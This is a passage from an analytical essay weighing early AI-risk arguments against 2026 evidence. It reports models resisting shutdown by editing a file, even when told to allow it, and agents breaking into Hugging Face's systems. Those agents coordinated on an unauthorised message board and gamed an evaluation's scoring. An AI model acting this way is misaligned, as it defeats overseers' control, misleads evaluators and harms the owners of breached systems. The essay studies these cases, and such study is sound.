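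Soares handled his own testimony well. He reread the abstract of his paper, which readers can check for themselves, and said it supported his sense that he was not suffering from hindsight bias. He also recalled that Yudkowsky had often talked about cases in which people's approval is a poor guide, but he said he had not looked for the passages, so this recollection is a lead for someone to follow up.

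The critics were relying on memory too. One reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that "we" had thought in 2007 that nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form. The reviewer explained that a superintelligence could have done it, but would have killed everyone. This recollection fits the evidence about when people expected AI to understand human values, but it is unclear how many people "we" includes. The reviewer also admitted that they found it hard to remember changing their mind as an adult, and suspected that this was common.

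In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay, that its example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that its point was the complexity of human values. The Outcome Pump, the device in the example, is not an AI. But Yudkowsky also says the point belongs to a larger argument about what people have to get an AI to want, so readers had reason to take the essay as a parable about AI. One of them complained that such corrections make the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer with bad readers, and thought someone who read the essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008. That is probably true of the wording, though the reader from 2008 may know more about what people were arguing over then.

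Yudkowsky also accused Barnett of anachronism. Barnett had said that the essay portrayed a problem of "outer alignment", and Yudkowsky replied that somebody else had invented the distinction between inner and outer alignment years later, and that he did not think of the problem in that way. Barnett answered that he was using the term only to describe the problem, without claiming that Yudkowsky had it in mind. This is a good defence against the charge of attributing the concept to him, but the term still fits badly, since nobody trains the Outcome Pump. Barnett could have written "the difficulty of saying exactly which outcomes you want", which would have made his point without starting a second dispute. (Soares used both terms in 2023 to describe his own earlier explanations, so the objection is not one that all of MIRI shared.)

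Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same difficulty as their replies to Barnett. They argue that developers grow today's AI systems through training rather than craft them piece by piece, and they call one chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book is good evidence of what they believe now but weak evidence of what Yudkowsky meant in 2007, because it discusses a kind of system that the Outcome Pump story does not mention.

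The forum's copy of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now opens with the author's 2024 note, so readers see his correction before the essay. Another online edition has no note and starts with the essay's epigraph, a long and carefully worded wish. A historian should quote the essay as a source for 2007 and the note as a source for 2024.

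## May early AI risk arguments be judged by what deep learning has shown?

The dispute over GPT-4 concerned one system and one old problem, but there is now far more evidence to argue about. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that made them, and some had broken into computers without permission. Some readers think these events prove the early authors right. Others think deep learning works so differently from what those authors imagined that their arguments no longer apply. Both groups are making present-based evaluations, but often of different things.

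### Four kinds of judgement

Someone who asks whether an early author "was right" may want to know any of these:

- whether a claim was true
- whether it was reasonable on the evidence then available
- whether the argument for it was valid, meaning that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are
- whether the author forecast well

Tycho Brahe's case against a moving Earth shows how the answers can differ. He argued that if the Earth circled the sun, the stars would seem to shift slightly over the year. He saw no shift and concluded that the Earth stands still. His conclusion was false, but it was reasonable in the 1580s, because the alternative was to suppose that the stars were hundreds of times farther away than Saturn, and nobody had independent evidence of that. The argument is valid only with the extra premise that the stars are close enough for the shift to be visible, and that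 premise is false. When Friedrich Bessel measured a star's shift in 1838, it was around a hundredth of the smallest angle Tycho could measure.

Later knowledge can directly show whether a claim was true and whether a forecast was correct. It is much less useful for judging whether an author was reasonable. It may prompt a historian to look for evidence that the author could have had and neglected, but the outcome itself was not part of that evidence. Later knowledge also helps only indirectly in judging whether an argument was valid. A new discovery may draw attention to a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, but the argument was invalid from the start, and a careful reader could have noticed this at the time.

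### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an author wrote in 2008 that there was an 80 per cent chance that most homes would have a household robot by 2020. Most homes did not, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, because a forecaster whose 80 per cent forecasts come true exactly 80 per cent of the time will still score 0.64 on one in five of them.

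Suppose the same invented author also wrote, "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will resist being switched off." This claim cannot be scored until somebody builds a superintelligence, which may never happen. The behaviour of weaker systems may count for or against it, but only if we assume that a superintelligence would resemble them in the relevant way. Many of the central claims in early AI risk writing have this conditional form.

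Some early writers also forecast when specific events would happen. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected several of Yudkowsky's forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction, probably within about 15 years. In 2001 he thought his small institute would probably create an AI more capable than people by around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts failed. Garfinkel wanted to persuade readers to defer less to Yudkowsky's later, very pessimistic estimates of the danger from AI.

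Garfinkel said he had picked discouraging examples, and he credited Yudkowsky with taking AI risk seriously before most people did. A list chosen this way cannot show how accurate Yudkowsky's forecasts were on average, just as Willughby's difficult births could not show how good midwives were. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made these forecasts, and he later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The list is still a good reason to be wary of his dates, but it has almost no bearing on whether his conditional arguments are valid, because someone with terrible judgement about dates can still make valid arguments.

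### Could an AI improve itself rapidly?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could very quickly increase its own abilities, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* reprints the posts along with later material. The two debated the question again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

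Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would differ from earlier sources of improvement, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Evolution produced human brains that did not make evolution any faster, and engineers design better computers that do not redesign the engineers' brains. In both cases, whatever is making the improvements stays roughly constant. In the post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that an AI's self-improvement would either peter out or accelerate enormously. A gradual takeoff would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought unlikely.

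A simplified model makes the argument easier to examine. Let *A* be an AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

The exponent *p* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If *p* is below 1, percentage growth slows. If *p* is exactly 1, the AI improves by a constant percentage each year. If *p* is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time. For instance, with *p* = 2 and a starting ability of 1, *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. No real system can do that, so something the model leaves out must limit growth first, but ability could become very great before then.

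In these terms, Yudkowsky thought that *p* was unlikely to stay close to 1. A reader in 2008 could have pointed out a gap in the argument without knowing the future, because *p* need not be constant. Researchers may use up the easy ideas, or have to wait for experiments and new chips however clever they are. Yudkowsky later treated the size of the returns as the central question in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

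Hanson expected improvement to come from many places at once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought an AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people improved many technologies and each became a starting point for others. But calling his view "gradual" is misleading, because in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he extrapolated from those earlier revolutions and suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

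An economist writing on Econlib sides with Hanson, arguing that if a superintelligence came along, it would do so gradually and in a decentralised way. The economist also recommends learning about the world through observation rather than imagination, and by 2026 there were deep learning systems to observe.

### What the companies reported in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covered how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

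Google DeepMind gave a different account the following month. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate.

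These reports are compatible, because a company can produce much more code without doing research much faster. Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, modelled this relation, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In the simplest version, researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every experiment needs both in fixed proportion. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of experiments.

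METR spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Their estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies.

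METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The figure of about two is well supported as METR's judgement, but outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

This acceleration has, in part, the cause that Yudkowsky described. A better model helps researchers build the next one, which is the kind of feedback loop that his comparison with ordinary engineering was meant to illustrate. But in 2008 he was thinking mainly of an AI that rewrites itself. In 2026 the gains came chiefly from AI assisting human researchers, and Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Each turn of the loop still required human decisions and a new round of training on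 a great many chips.

Hanson's view also has some support, because several large companies were advancing together, with enormous investment and many separate improvements, and no obscure project had overtaken them all. But he had expected developers to gain a great deal by trading and copying each other's innovations. The leading companies keep their best models to themselves for a time, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to hide information that could help competitors.

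METR's estimate cannot show which of the two men is right about what will happen next. In the model with *p* = 2, halfway through the time it takes ability to become infinite, ability has only doubled, and its percentage growth rate has doubled too. An observer at that point would measure progress at twice its original pace, but would measure the same if AI had given researchers a single lasting boost. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the pace changes as models improve and whether shortages of chips or ideas are starting to slow it.

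Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thinks the answer is already fairly clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), he notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Events will soon test this forecast, but it does not yet show that Yudkowsky's claim was true, because that claim was about what an AI would do once it could carry on the research without people.

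The claims of the 2008 debate should therefore be judged separately. AI can speed up AI research substantially, but whether a self-sufficient AI researcher would improve explosively remains open. Yudkowsky was reasonable to take this feedback loop seriously, but his argument gave too little reason to rule out a long middle period in which people and AI systems do the work together. The debate is hard to score as a forecast because so little of it came with dates and probabilities.

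According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate is correct, people who worked with the latest models every day also guessed low, with much better evidence than Hanson had in 2008. A historian who blames Hanson for underestimating self-improvement should take this into account.

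### The argument for instrumental convergence

Early authors also argued about what a capable AI would do to achieve its goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, an influential statement of this idea, Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He wrote that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off and would "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". It would not need to fear death or dislike people to do this, because it could not win games while switched off and could calculate more moves with more computers.

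Omohundro reasoned that a system able to improve itself would tend to become more consistent in pursuing its goals, because inconsistent choices waste resources. It would then act more and more like an agent with a utility function.

Bostrom put the thesis more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called a means convergent if it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list included preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources. He also noted exceptions. For example, an agent that expects others to complete its work might have little reason to survive.

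Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved mathematical versions of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose an agent can turn left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can reach any of three other outcomes. If we assign a value to each of the four outcomes at random, in the same way for each, the best outcome lies to the right three times out of four. An agent that always chooses the best outcome therefore usually avoids being switched off.

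The theorem assumes that goals are chosen at random and that the agent always acts optimally. Turner later criticized how people had applied it, arguing in *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* (2024) that training does not pick a goal at random and does not produce an agent that pursues its reward as a goal. If he is right, the theorem still holds, but its premises do not describe trained networks.

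Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a related argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). Some writers had suggested that training might well produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later, partly because many different goals would lead an AI to do this. Belrose and Pope replied that the same style of counting would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on new examples. Far more networks fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. Evan Hubinger answered that simpler programs should get more weight in the count. Networks would then be expected to do well on new examples, but schemers might still be likely.

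These critics had an advantage over Omohundro and Bostrom, who wrote before anyone had trained capable general-purpose agents. But part of the objection could have been raised at the time. Bostrom's thesis is about what would help an agent with a goal, and a reader in 2012 could have asked why a given AI would have a goal of that kind.

### Evidence from shutdown experiments

In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, tested whether language models would let a computer shut them down. They gave a model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the machine would shut down before the model finished. The model could prevent this by changing a file. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

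This looks much like Omohundro's chess robot, but the models might have misunderstood their instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the models had treated the shutdown as an obstacle the user wanted them to get round. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over solving the problems, the models stopped interfering.

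Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade reported further tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some newer models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, up to 97 per cent of the time in one setup. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording and rose when the prompt mentioned the model's survival.

In Omohundro's account, a system would resist shutdown because being shut down would keep it from finishing its task, so it would be a mistake to dismiss these results on the grounds that a model was only trying to finish its task. Confusion over instructions is a different cause that explains some of the results well, but it does not easily explain interference that continues after the researchers have forbidden it.

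### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had coordinated the attack for several days on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). The agents had quickly found a way to cheat in the evaluation, and they spent much of their effort getting the scoring system to accept it.

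Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the events "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had thought possible. The events closely match the chess robot example, since in both cases a system with a limited task breaks into other people's computers without being asked.

To decide whether the match supports the old argument, one has to ask why the agents did it. Different causes could produce the same behaviour, and each would leave different traces:

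| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent works out that breaking in would help it reach its goal | It gives this reason, and stops when access would no longer help |
| Training has rewarded getting past obstacles, and the habit persists | It does the same where there is nothing to gain |
| The agent misunderstands what it may do | It stops when people make the limits clear |
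| The agent imitates accounts of AI systems in its training data | Models trained without such accounts do it less |

The investigators' findings fit the first row fairly well. The agents wanted information about how the evaluation worked, and they used it to try to get a better score. Breaking in was a means to an end, as in Omohundro's account. Habit may also have played a part, because models that earned high scores in training by getting past obstacles may get past obstacles again with very little reasoning about goals.

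The incident is much weaker evidence that systems with *different* goals converge on the same means. All these agents came from one company and were taking the same kind of test, so the 1,200 agents are not 1,200 independent cases. They also showed little sign of wanting resources or survival beyond what the evaluation called for. To test convergence, researchers would have to give similar systems a variety of goals and see whether they sought the same things.

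The incident also does not refute Belrose and Pope. They argued that counting possible goals gives no reason to expect schemers with hidden, long-term aims. The agents pursued a high score, which is close to what their training had rewarded. That is a serious failure, but "reward hacking" describes it better than "scheming" does.

Anthropic's incidents were different. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

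In the Anthropic cases, the models' task was to break into systems, and they attacked the wrong ones. Omohundro's robot breaks into computers although its task is to play chess. The cases therefore resemble his prediction, but their cause is not quite the one he gave. They do support a broader worry he shared, that a system pursuing a task will give too little weight to the harm it causes along the way.

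Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI incident, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her and that it was a major warning shot. Her surprise and Mowshowitz's sense of vindication can both be justified, because someone can accept that capable agents will tend to seek forbidden access without expecting hundreds of them to organise an attack in July 2026. The old arguments described a tendency but gave hardly any dates, so it is easy to pick out a striking event afterwards and treat it as confirmation. A fair test would also count the occasions when agents could have gained from breaking in and did not. At least one agent in the OpenAI incident decided to take no part.

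### When the prediction is in the training data

The last cause in the table creates a problem that historians of astronomy never face, since astronomers' predictions about Mars do not affect Mars. Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which include Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, years of discussion about them and a great deal of science fiction. A model that resists shutdown might therefore be reasoning to Omohundro's conclusion, or reproducing a familiar story about what AIs do.

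Turner made this worry prominent in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025). Cameron Tice and colleagues tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models that saw more documents about misbehaving AI misbehaved more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent.

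The experiment shows that such texts can influence models of that size on those tests, but not that they caused the incidents of 2026, which involved much more capable models with a great deal of further training. It still weakens any simple claim of vindication, because an author gets less credit for a correct prediction if it helped cause the event. In this respect, AI agents may be what Hacking calls an interactive kind, like people who change in response to a diagnosis.

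### Judging in both directions

Loison proposes that a historian who judges the past by the present must also use the past to criticise the present. Current AI systems expose limits in the old arguments. Omohundro and Bostrom usually wrote about a single agent with stable goals. A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions and surroundings, and copies of one model can do different things in the same incident. Utility functions describe such a system poorly, even if further training makes it more consistent. The old arguments also barely covered the long period in which AI systems would be useful, partly trustworthy assistants, closely involved in building their successors.

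Investors and AI companies are also open to criticism. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's spending as a bet on AI that improves itself, in The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He admitted that today's revenue could not justify the spending. For the bet to succeed, self-improvement has to be strong enough to repay an enormous investment and slow enough for people to stay in control. That is close to the "keyhole" that Yudkowsky thought improbable in 2008. He may have been wrong about the odds, but investors and companies who rely on this outcome need to argue that it is likely, and AI's steady improvement so far is not enough to show that.

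In his 2008 paper, Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to argue that a harmless task gives no protection if harmful means would help to complete it. Developers often treated an evaluation as safe because the task was artificial and the agents were supposed to be isolated, but OpenAI's agents found harmful means of completing their task in an evaluation of their abilities. An engineer who had taken the paper seriously would have had a reason to check the isolation more carefully, whatever they thought of its claims about utility functions.

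Companies also rely on warning thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take further precautions. This assumes that they will recognise when their models reach a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The debate of 2008 shows why such disagreements matter. If progress feeds on itself, noticing a few months late is more dangerous than it would be if progress were steady.

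### A standard that changes every month

Canguilhem could judge Descartes by a concept of the reflex that physiologists had used for generations. Anyone who judges early AI risk writing by the present state of AI has a much less settled standard.

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate shows how much the verdict on an argument depends on when it is judged. One dispute was over whether a powerful AI would need a vast stock of knowledge or mainly a good general learning method. In the post *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson sided with Lenat's project of entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that this was evidence for his side.

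A few years later the leading systems were language models, which learn from a large body of human writing. That seems to favour Hanson, who had stressed accumulated knowledge. But nobody enters the facts by hand, and most of the models' abilities come from one general training method, which seems to favour Yudkowsky. Reviewers in 2017 and 2023 could have reached opposite conclusions about the same posts by citing the best AI of their day.

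By 2026 the standard was changing even faster. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks before METR reported about 2. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, but at the end of November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The facts may have changed between the two statements, or the statements may have been about different things. A historian who had relied on the October report alone would have had to revise the account by the end of the year.

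The choice of measure matters as well as the date. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have trained their models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so what AI can do now may partly reflect what they have recently chosen to train for. Public tests also leave out much of what matters here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

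These changes affect some judgements more than others. Whether Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument is valid does not depend on which model is newest, and neither does what Omohundro could have known in 2008. But judgements of his forecast of how advanced systems would behave are much more likely to change, because each new generation of models supplies new evidence. Anyone who judges that forecast should name the systems and give the date, as in "In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to help them score well on a test, which is the kind of behaviour Omohundro expected, though it does not show that AI systems with other goals would do the same." That sentence will remain true even if later models change how much the incident matters.
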